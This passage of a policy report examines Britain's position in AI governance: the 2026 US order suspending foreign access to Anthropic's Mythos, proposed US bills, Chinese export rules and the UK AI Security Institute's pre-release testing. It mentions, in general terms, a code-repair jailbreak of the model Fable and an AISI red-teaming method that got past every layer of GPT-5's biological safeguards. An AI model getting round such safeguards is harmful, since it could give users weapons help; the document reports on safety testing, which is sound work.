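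Anthropic received Commerce's letter ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, which was after 10 p.m. in London. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same, and that AISI, the US government and private testers had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

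The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled without warning. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so many of them probably had a worse service rather than none.

In a Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister said that Britain's AISI had been one of the few organisations to test both models before release. Testing them gave Britain no say in whether its own hospitals could use them. When a peer asked whether Washington would lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, the minister replied that American export decisions were not for her to discuss.

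Downing Street reportedly spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but none came. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relied on the same source, so it is not independent confirmation. The New Statesman (2026) described a scenario in which Britain gets the best tier of access to American AI because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June, membership did not help any of the four junior partners.

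When Mythos 5 partially returned on 26 June, all the organisations that Commerce approved to use it were American, Chatham House reported. For several days, therefore, American infrastructure operators could use the model to look for flaws in software that British operators also run, but British operators could not use it.

OpenAI said it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no order required it to. It objected that such a process keeps the best tools from "global partners", as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the scheme is now "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a longstanding opponent of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

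#### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department's legal case was weak. The letter to Anthropic was the first in which the department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

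Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the department's best reply, that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on enough of the original's answers. The essay objects that engineers can also work backwards from an ordinary program to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

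An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later. Britain could not have relied on an American court to restore access sooner. Anthropic had obeyed the order within about a day, though it publicly disagreed with it, and it needed the government's goodwill for its next release.

### American testing and the bills in Congress

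American officials also see new models early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, adding to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI has agreements with four of the five laboratories in Epoch's table, including London-based Google DeepMind.

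CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, much like AISI's arrangements with the same companies. But a developer that refuses to work with CAISI is refusing a department that can restrict its exports, a power AISI's parent department doesn't have.

Congress has considered writing federal oversight into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

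| Proposal | What sets it apart | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | Proposed bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

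This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

Britain might still need its own law if one of these proposals did pass. A British minister might argue, most plausibly under the MONITOR Act, that an American regulator would stop dangerous models before they reached anyone. But that regulator would judge danger to Americans, under a president who could change its priorities, and might not give British officials its results. The existing scheme already leaves foreign governments' access unclear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the finished framework would stay private and that nobody outside knew whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. In October, Conner's *The Many Open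 Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

An American law would probably make a British one easier to pass. If a developer already had to wait for American approval, AISI could test the model during the same period, and the developer would lose few extra sales because of the British test. British ministers could also answer the charge that they were singling out American companies.

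CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. In all nine, developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ on outside testing. Legislators removed a requirement to use outside evaluators from California's SB 53 and New York's law, while Illinois kept one. A British law limited to the four common duties would require little new from American companies, but the compulsory outside testing that Reynolds opposes would go further than most American states have.

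### Dependence, pressure and the wish to align

Britain may give way to Washington because it needs American AI models, because American officials threaten it, or because its own ministers want to stay close to American policy. These reasons differ, although newspapers often call all of them pressure. A government can resist a threat or change its mind about staying close to American policy, but it would take years to stop depending on American AI.

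The June withdrawals are the best evidence of dependence. Another sign came in September, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations for testing before release but not to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift". Anthropic had not explained its decision. AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the shift was not general. Dependence did not stop ministers from proposing a month later to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, although it was Reynolds's main argument against a law in December.

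American trade and diplomatic pressure on Britain has centred on older digital rules. Since 2020 Britain has charged a 2% digital services tax on the British revenue of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces, most of them American. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, wherever they are based. Shehadi recalls in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that the US vice president, JD Vance, told the prime minister, Keir Starmer, that British policing of online speech also affected American companies. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over digital rules and food standards.

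Britain has resisted much of the American pressure. It kept its digital services tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, whereas Canada dropped a similar tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, even though 4chan was suing it in an American court. Ofcom also opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, threatened sanctions if Britain blocked X. Ofcom continued its investigation, and X restricted the feature within days. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, so Ofcom was only partly responsible for the change.

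American pressure led Britain to narrow its demand for access to Apple's encrypted storage. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped a demand that would have exposed Americans' data. In October British media reported a new order that covered only British users. This is only one case, but if Washington treats AI the same way, it may tolerate a British rule for British users and oppose one that changes the model for everybody.

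It is harder to prove that a government follows Washington by choice, because there is no threat to report. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that Britain and the United States both refused to back the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, after American objections to its wording. Downing Street said it refused because the text had too little on national security and practical governance. Ministers also delayed their promised AI bill, reportedly to stay in step with Trump. Yet Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, some months before Washington dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. And in April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for less dependence on foreign technology companies and more cooperation on AI regulation with middle powers, meaning influential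 states much smaller than the United States, China or the EU.

### What China adds

American controls work on companies that want something from the American government. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the voluntary framework relies on companies seeking to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." Britain has even less to offer companies or threaten them with. If it banned an app, as Italy banned DeepSeek's, people could still download the model's weights.

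Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open models work only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication, when only Beijing has authority over the developer.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but the draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the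 listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which restricted remote use. British companies could still send questions to a server in China or use a Kimi model they had already downloaded. But if Beijing decided that the next Kimi was too valuable or too dangerous to publish, Britain would lose its newest alternative to American AI, again without any part in the decision. The ministry has said that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. A Chinese licence requirement could therefore also stop a dangerous open model from being published, which no British law can do.

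### Whether rules hand the lead to rivals

Opponents of national rules often argue that a country that restrains its own developers only helps foreign ones. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling competing models. During the withdrawal, more than 80 cyber security leaders asked Washington to lift the controls, partly because China's Kimi 2.7 remained freely available.

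A rule can affect how fast a company develops its models or only when it sells them. Chatham House observes that restricting a model just before release does not slow the frontier, because the developer can keep working on the next one, although it loses sales in the meantime. In December, Raschka measured a 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. A 30-day review would shorten that lead by about a third for the models customers can buy, but would not slow development.

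The evidence so far doesn't support the stronger form of the argument. American models still held the top places in November, five months after the withdrawals. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the public, and their models have remained competitive. Those rules mainly concern political content, so they may burden developers less than a safety test would, and American limits on chip sales probably burden Chinese developers much more. Rules that stopped training for months would test developers' competitiveness more severely, but neither country has imposed any.

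The argument is weak in Britain's case. Conditions on sales in Britain would apply equally to Chinese and American companies, and they would not stop DeepMind from doing research. But if Britain limited research in London, Google could move the work to California.

Unpredictable rules may help rivals more than strict rules do. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led European customers to look for alternatives to American technology. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary at the time, expects the June order to have a similar effect in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). He notes that 46 countries are already putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to give a country more control over the AI it uses. Most of those plans must predate June, so they are evidence of existing interest in sovereign AI rather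 than of the order's effect.

### Openings left by American politics

American policy has changed so often that a smaller country may gain by ignoring it. In 2023 Washington required developers to report on their largest models. In 2025 it dropped the requirement, then backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. A year later it was sending letters to have models switched off. A British law written to match any one of these positions would soon have differed from American policy. Britain did better by keeping AISI running throughout, because companies already knew the British testers when the United States returned to testing models before release.

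Political disputes can also push companies towards other countries. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to license its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Weeks later Anthropic announced an expansion in London, with offices for 800 people. Britain gained jobs and contacts from the expansion, but Anthropic still withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI that September.

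Chatham House argues that the disruption creates new coalitions and that middle powers can cooperate on evidence and crisis planning. But it also calls a minimum level of global governance "a non-starter without the US and its powerful AI companies". The EU's experience supports this caution, because the EU kept its own law but still needed American permission to use Mythos. Anthropic offered it access to the model in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the export order blocked the offer within days. An EU spokesperson insisted afterwards that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

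### Building a model or securing access to one

Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords in June that Britain should train a sovereign model. He thought the institute could lead this for millions of pounds rather than billions, using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. Such a model might summarise hospital records well enough, but it is unlikely to compete with models from developers that spend thousands of times as much.

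The British government hopes to develop technologies in the AI supply chain that other countries can't do without. It has committed £1.6 billion, with £500 million for a fund for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. The Netherlands already has such a technology, because the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Yet American officials persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling those machines to China, so even a monopoly on essential equipment did not free a small ally from American pressure.

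In a white paper summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski advise against trying to build a British frontier model. They recommend running powerful models on equipment in Britain, beyond the reach of a "foreign kill switch", and negotiating guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Google already sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's own disconnected servers. A foreign government could block updates to such a copy but could not switch it off remotely.

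Guarantees of access may be harder to get. G7 leaders discussed access for trusted allies at their summit in France, days after the June order (The Nightly, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*), but in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Woodward and Rogoyski warn Washington that unexplained restrictions have drawbacks. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States might have denied it the GPS signal.

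They also argued in August that a pound spent on basic cyber security protected critical infrastructure better than a pound spent on training an advanced model, because AI had not yet found new ways into well-defended networks. By December, AISI had reported that two OpenAI models could break into a hardened simulated network with no planted weaknesses, although no defenders were active and the models had some extra access at the start. Basic security is still worth paying for, but hospitals and banks now have a stronger reason to want the best models for their own defence.

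A fallback would also give Britain more freedom to regulate. If public services could switch within a day to an open-weight model on British servers, they would lose roughly three months of progress instead of the whole service if a developer left over a testing law. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if Washington asked allies to do the same, an ally's main supply of AI and its fallback would both depend on the American government.

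## Influence through testing: the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic gave AISI access to its first Mythos model almost immediately, though no British law obliged it to cooperate. The EU's cyber security agency spent weeks asking for access. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic let judge the model's safety, and AISI published an evaluation within a week.

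A tester with no legal power can still change what companies do. It may discover something a company needs to know, for example that a certain phrasing will get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If enough people trust its tests, companies also begin to design their products to do well on them.

Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997, gained influence through testing. It can't ban a car, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star, sales collapsed and Rover stopped making the car within a year. Rover would have dropped the ageing design soon anyway, but other manufacturers came to see a good rating as necessary. Euro NCAP can buy any car from a dealer, crash it and publish the result. AISI can do something similar with a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's permission to test one before release, and much of what it finds stays private.

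### Money, staff and agreements

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that summer. In November, at the time of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on advanced AI safety.

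By 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. But Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. More than 100 technical specialists work there, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament.

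Developers were slow to give AISI access to their models. In April 2024, ten months after Sunak announced that three companies would give Britain early access, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June, and OpenAI did the same with its o1 model later in the year. During 2025 the government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them legally binding. The research agreement with DeepMind also covers joint work, for example on how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

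### The course of a pre-release test

A developer first gives AISI access to a nearly finished version of the model, usually through a private connection to the developer's servers, so AISI can use the model without holding its weights. Some developers also supply a version trained to answer every request. Testers need this version to measure what the model can do, because the ordinary version may refuse.

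AISI's accounts of its early tests, some of which it ran jointly with its American counterpart, describe several kinds of test. Testers ask the model large sets of questions, for example on laboratory methods in biology, and software marks most of the answers. They also give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a practice network. Specialists question it at length to see whether it offers useful help that a fixed set of questions would miss. Other staff try to get past its safeguards. AISI compares the results with those of older models and, where it can, with those of human experts.

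After testing a model, AISI sends its findings to the developer, who decides what to change. It does not pass or fail models, and it has said since its early days that it takes no responsibility for companies' release decisions.

The time a developer allows for testing affects what the testers can conclude. Suppose a model fails at a hacking task n times in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest true success rate p that fits this result satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. After 20 failures, p is 14%, so the model might still succeed about once in seven attempts. After 300 failures, p is 1%. A developer that allows testers only a few days may therefore get a reassuring result that is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

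| What AISI wants | What a company may do instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Refuse | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 |
| The model before release | Provide it afterwards | Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 |
| Details of the safeguards | Provide only the finished product | OpenAI shared the details for GPT-5 |
| Every flaw fixed before release | Release the model while still working on a fix | OpenAI did this with one flaw in GPT-5 |
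| Publication | Keep the test confidential | Google took five months to say whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Even a thorough test before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

AISI's clearest effect on a product was on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The writer held a Google policy fellowship, but her account mostly matches OpenAI's.

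OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, unpublished details of their design and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. With this information, AISI's testers could find weaknesses faster than an outside attacker could. In response to their reports, OpenAI changed its software, retrained some filters and changed how it enforced its rules on users.

CEPA's account is slightly too generous, however. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, one of AISI's methods got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the report. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and lost their account. A user who got past the safeguards would also still need materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon.

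AISI's testing led to changes in GPT-5, and there is no sign that it delayed the model. OpenAI used other outside testers who might have found some of the same flaws, so AISI's share of the credit is uncertain. But OpenAI is unlikely to have shared so much confidential information for tests it considered a formality.

Other cases are harder to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but their source is the annual report of the government department that ran AISI. CEPA reports that AISI has tested more than 30 models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Companies still kept releasing models, and no public evidence shows that an AISI finding ever stopped or delayed a release.

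### Hacking tests and risk ratings

Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos, so AISI's evaluation did not cause the restriction. The evaluation was useful to people outside the company, who had reason to doubt Anthropic's claims because a developer gains publicity by calling its own product dangerously powerful. AISI could confirm that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models. The network that Mythos beat in AISI's tests was small and weakly defended, so CEPA goes too far when it describes AISI as warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

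GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardened practice network, succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin reports that they did it in five hours. AISI's own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 and notes that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. OpenAI's safeguards were switched off for the test, so the results don't show whether an ordinary customer could get the models to do the same.

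OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI concluded that its results supported the rating. Outside confirmation is useful because the rating determines how much protection a model gets, and a company may be tempted to choose a lower one. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI would have rated the models differently without AISI, and OpenAI had already released both when AISI published the results on 1 December.

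Anthropic used AISI's work in a similar way in May 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It did so mainly because its own tests could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its safety report mentioned that the British and American institutes had also tested the model, but did not suggest that their results were decisive.

Governments have fewer sources of their own and may depend on AISI more. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or roughly twelvefold in a year and a half. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the finding in his statement on that summer's accidents with AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). He also told MPs that AISI had reported one of those incidents, so the testers have had some trouble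 controlling agents too.

### The spread of AISI's methods

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, as a free download. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them (including which tools it may use) and a method of scoring. If testers in Tokyo run the same test with the same settings, they can compare their results directly with London's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

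Testers abroad would have needed software even if Britain had not written any, but because they chose Inspect, they started from AISI's decisions about details such as how to record an agent's actions. This gives AISI influence over how models are tested, but developers still decide for themselves, in their safety frameworks, how much danger is acceptable.

It is harder to tell how many countries set up an institute because Britain had. The United States announced its own a few days after Sunak announced Britain's, too soon for simple copying. In February 2024 Japan opened an AI Safety Institute, which was also the name of Britain's at the time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, and that help is better evidence of British influence than the dates are. But Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that he doubted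 any single outside tester could set global standards.

AISI also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at Bletchley as a review of the scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Running the secretariat lets Britain help organise the evidence diplomats use in their arguments, though Bengio and the other writers decide what goes into the report. The report does not recommend policies, and no company is known to have changed a release because of it.

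The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission because anyone can download them. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For a hospital worried about attacks, these figures are more useful than the three-month gap that Raschka measured on general benchmarks, and the longer gap gives it a little more time.

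### The letter of 29 November

AISI can also try to change what British ministers do. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The taskforce reports directly to Andy Burnham, so AISI can reach him through Leung.

Two months later AISI's directors wrote to Burnham themselves. AISI's website lists the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Downing Street released all four pages the next day. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, the Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026) summarised it as a warning that a new advance had sped up AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control. His newspaper added that the letter had alarmed Burnham, whose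 government had until then taken a more relaxed approach to AI than the rest of Europe.

On the day the letter came out, Burnham told MPs about his four principles for AI companies, which include checks by independent experts. The letter is unlikely to have prompted these principles, since a prime minister doesn't draw them up overnight. He may have published it because it supported what he already planned to say. Less than a week later, Reynolds ruled out making independent tests a legal duty. AISI had evidently got the government's attention but had not settled its policy, and nothing suggests that any company held back a model because of the letter.

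### Seventeen days in the autumn

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI had received none of them, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute.

Politico explained this two days later, reporting that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan quotes a senior official's reason, "Because they're American companies", and notes that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had applied it unevenly, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

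The US government soon reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the companies could share their models with AISI again, a story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI had been without early access for 17 days. On the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan told Parliament that Britain had spent weeks talking to the laboratories and the US government, including at a gathering with the king at Dumfries House in Scotland. He added that AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

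The September releases are close to an experiment on AISI's importance. Two leading companies put new models on sale without its tests, and neither appears to have waited for them. AISI's work may make a product safer, but companies do not treat it as a condition of release. In public, British ministers could do little except appeal to the companies' sense of responsibility. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan asks developers to listen to their own scientists and not to release systems whose risks they cannot control.

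The episode also shows that Britain had something to bargain with, since it recovered the access within three weeks without passing a law. Downing Street's June request for an exemption had failed. It is easier to ask an ally to allow free testing, which also benefits American companies.

### How much AISI owes to DeepMind

If AISI exists mainly because DeepMind is in London, other countries can't easily copy it, and Britain's influence depends on Google's plans for its London office. DeepMind has helped AISI. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from DeepMind, and CEPA reports that the institute recruited leading staff from DeepMind and other laboratories, which helped to build trust with the companies. DeepMind has also made London a place where researchers can change AI jobs without moving home, which makes a few years in government less risky for them.

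Yet hosting laboratories has not been enough elsewhere. The United States hosts far more of the industry than Britain does, but AISI became better known for testing than its American counterpart. Congress gave the American institute $10 million in 2024, while Britain had set aside £100 million for its taskforce the year before. Bradley attributes AISI's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Of these, only the supply of talented staff depends much on DeepMind, and Leung joined AISI from OpenAI, an American company.

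Being located near DeepMind has not guaranteed AISI access either. DeepMind was the most cooperative developer in early 2024, but a year later it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public could use it. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, had let AISI test several models before release.

Public money and an early start therefore seem to have mattered more than DeepMind, although Britain would have struggled to spend the money well without London's researchers. This is mostly good news for Britain, because AISI would remain there even if Google moved its managers to California. But another wealthy government that offered good salaries and left its scientists alone might build a comparable institute in a few years, and American agencies have already begun to test more models.

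### Whether a legal duty would secure access or end it

Constantin reports that officials fear AISI would lose its early access to models if a new regulator were created. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee instead sees the danger in relying on voluntary cooperation. It values AISI's work but warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

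The officials' fear is reasonable because companies give AISI much more than any law is likely to require. Parliament could make OpenAI hand over a model, but it would find it much harder to make OpenAI's engineers explain which parts of their safeguards they trust least. A company that expects a regulator to use its answers against it will have its lawyers write them, and AISI would probably have found fewer flaws in GPT-5 if OpenAI had done that.

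But compulsion doesn't always end cooperation. Drug companies must give medicines regulators their trial results, and they still ask those regulators for advice long before applying for approval, because they want their drugs approved. AI companies also have reasons to work with AISI. It can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyber attacks that no private tester has, and customers trust its opinion more than a developer's praise for its own product. These benefits would remain if the law required access, but they matter less to American companies than they used to, since testers in Washington can now offer much the same.

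The record so far supports the committee's position. No company is known to have withdrawn from AISI because of a British law or the prospect of one. Anthropic withheld two models and Google delivered one late while access was entirely voluntary, despite any goodwill Britain had earned by not regulating.

A law requiring tests before a model is sold in Britain would not have solved the problem in September either. Anthropic could have obeyed both governments by launching Claude Opus 5.5 everywhere except Britain until Washington agreed to share it with AISI. British customers would have had to wait longer without AISI getting the model any sooner, which is roughly what Reynolds fears. But Anthropic would have been losing British sales every day, giving it a stronger reason to press the White House to give way.

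Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access to models. They want it to help British testing companies grow, make Inspect the industry standard and study how to verify what developers claim about their models. AISI could do most of this even if every laboratory denied it access. But if its staff saw new models only when everyone else did, its tests would gradually go out of date, and foreign governments would have less reason to copy them.

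Parliament could also impose a narrower duty, requiring any company that gives a model to American government testers before release to give it to AISI at the same time. This would require no new kind of test. AISI would remain a research body, and another authority would enforce the rule. In most months the duty would require little that Anthropic and OpenAI don't already do, but in September it would have forced them to choose between complying with a British statute and complying with a White House request.

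## Whether Britain's commitments are credible without a law

A government's commitment is credible if others believe the government will keep it even when it has strong reasons not to. A British minister who restricted an AI model could face a quarrel with Washington, or a week of headlines about hospitals that had lost a useful tool. A company that had to choose between following a British statute and following a White House request would want to know whether Britain meant to enforce the statute.

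### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it insincerely costs the speaker no more than making it sincerely. A costly signal is an action that a bluffing government would avoid because it would cost more than the bluff could gain. Let B be what a government gains when others believe it, s the cost of an action to a sincere government, and b the cost to a bluffing one. Others can use the action to tell the two apart if s < B < b. A speech costs both governments almost nothing, so both will give it.

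In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, or it can tie its hands by making sure it will suffer if it later backs down. Britain's spending on AISI is a sunk cost. A statute that obliged ministers to restrict dangerous models would tie their hands, because a campaign group could take them to court for doing nothing.

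Suppose a foreign official starts with a 30% estimate that Britain is serious about regulating frontier AI. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the official should revise that estimate after seeing what Britain does. If p is the old estimate, x is the chance that a serious government would act as Britain did, and y is the chance that a bluffing government would do the same, the new estimate is px / (px + (1 − p)y).

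| What Britain does | Chance if serious | Chance if bluffing | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises rules in a speech | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Passes a binding law within two years | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Passes no law in those two years | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The delay changes the estimate much more than the speech, which barely affects it. But a serious government can also have good reasons for delay, such as a crowded timetable. If half of serious governments would also have missed the deadline, the estimate after two years without a law would be 19%.

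The Climate Change Act 2008 is a good example of Britain persuading other countries by binding itself. It committed Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050 and created an independent committee to report on progress. Britain produced less than 2% of the world's emissions, so the cuts alone could do little for the climate, but New Zealand modelled its own climate law on the Act in 2019. Because the targets were set in law and not just announced in a speech, people could challenge the government's plan for meeting them in court. In 2022 the High Court in London ruled that the plan was too vague to satisfy the Act, and ministers had to write another.

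A statute can't bind Britain permanently, because Parliament can repeal any law it passes. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. But she would have to win an election and then a vote in Parliament, whereas a minister can drop a voluntary policy quickly without either.

### The frontier AI bill that never came

Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. It set out five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. That August, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended a narrow AI bill in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), warning that other countries' rules might otherwise become the standard. The King's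 Speech that autumn, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include an AI bill.

In February 2024 the government accepted that it would probably need binding rules for the most capable models eventually, but said it should first understand the risks better. In its final report that May, summarised in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the same committee endorsed the sector-by-sector approach but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate.

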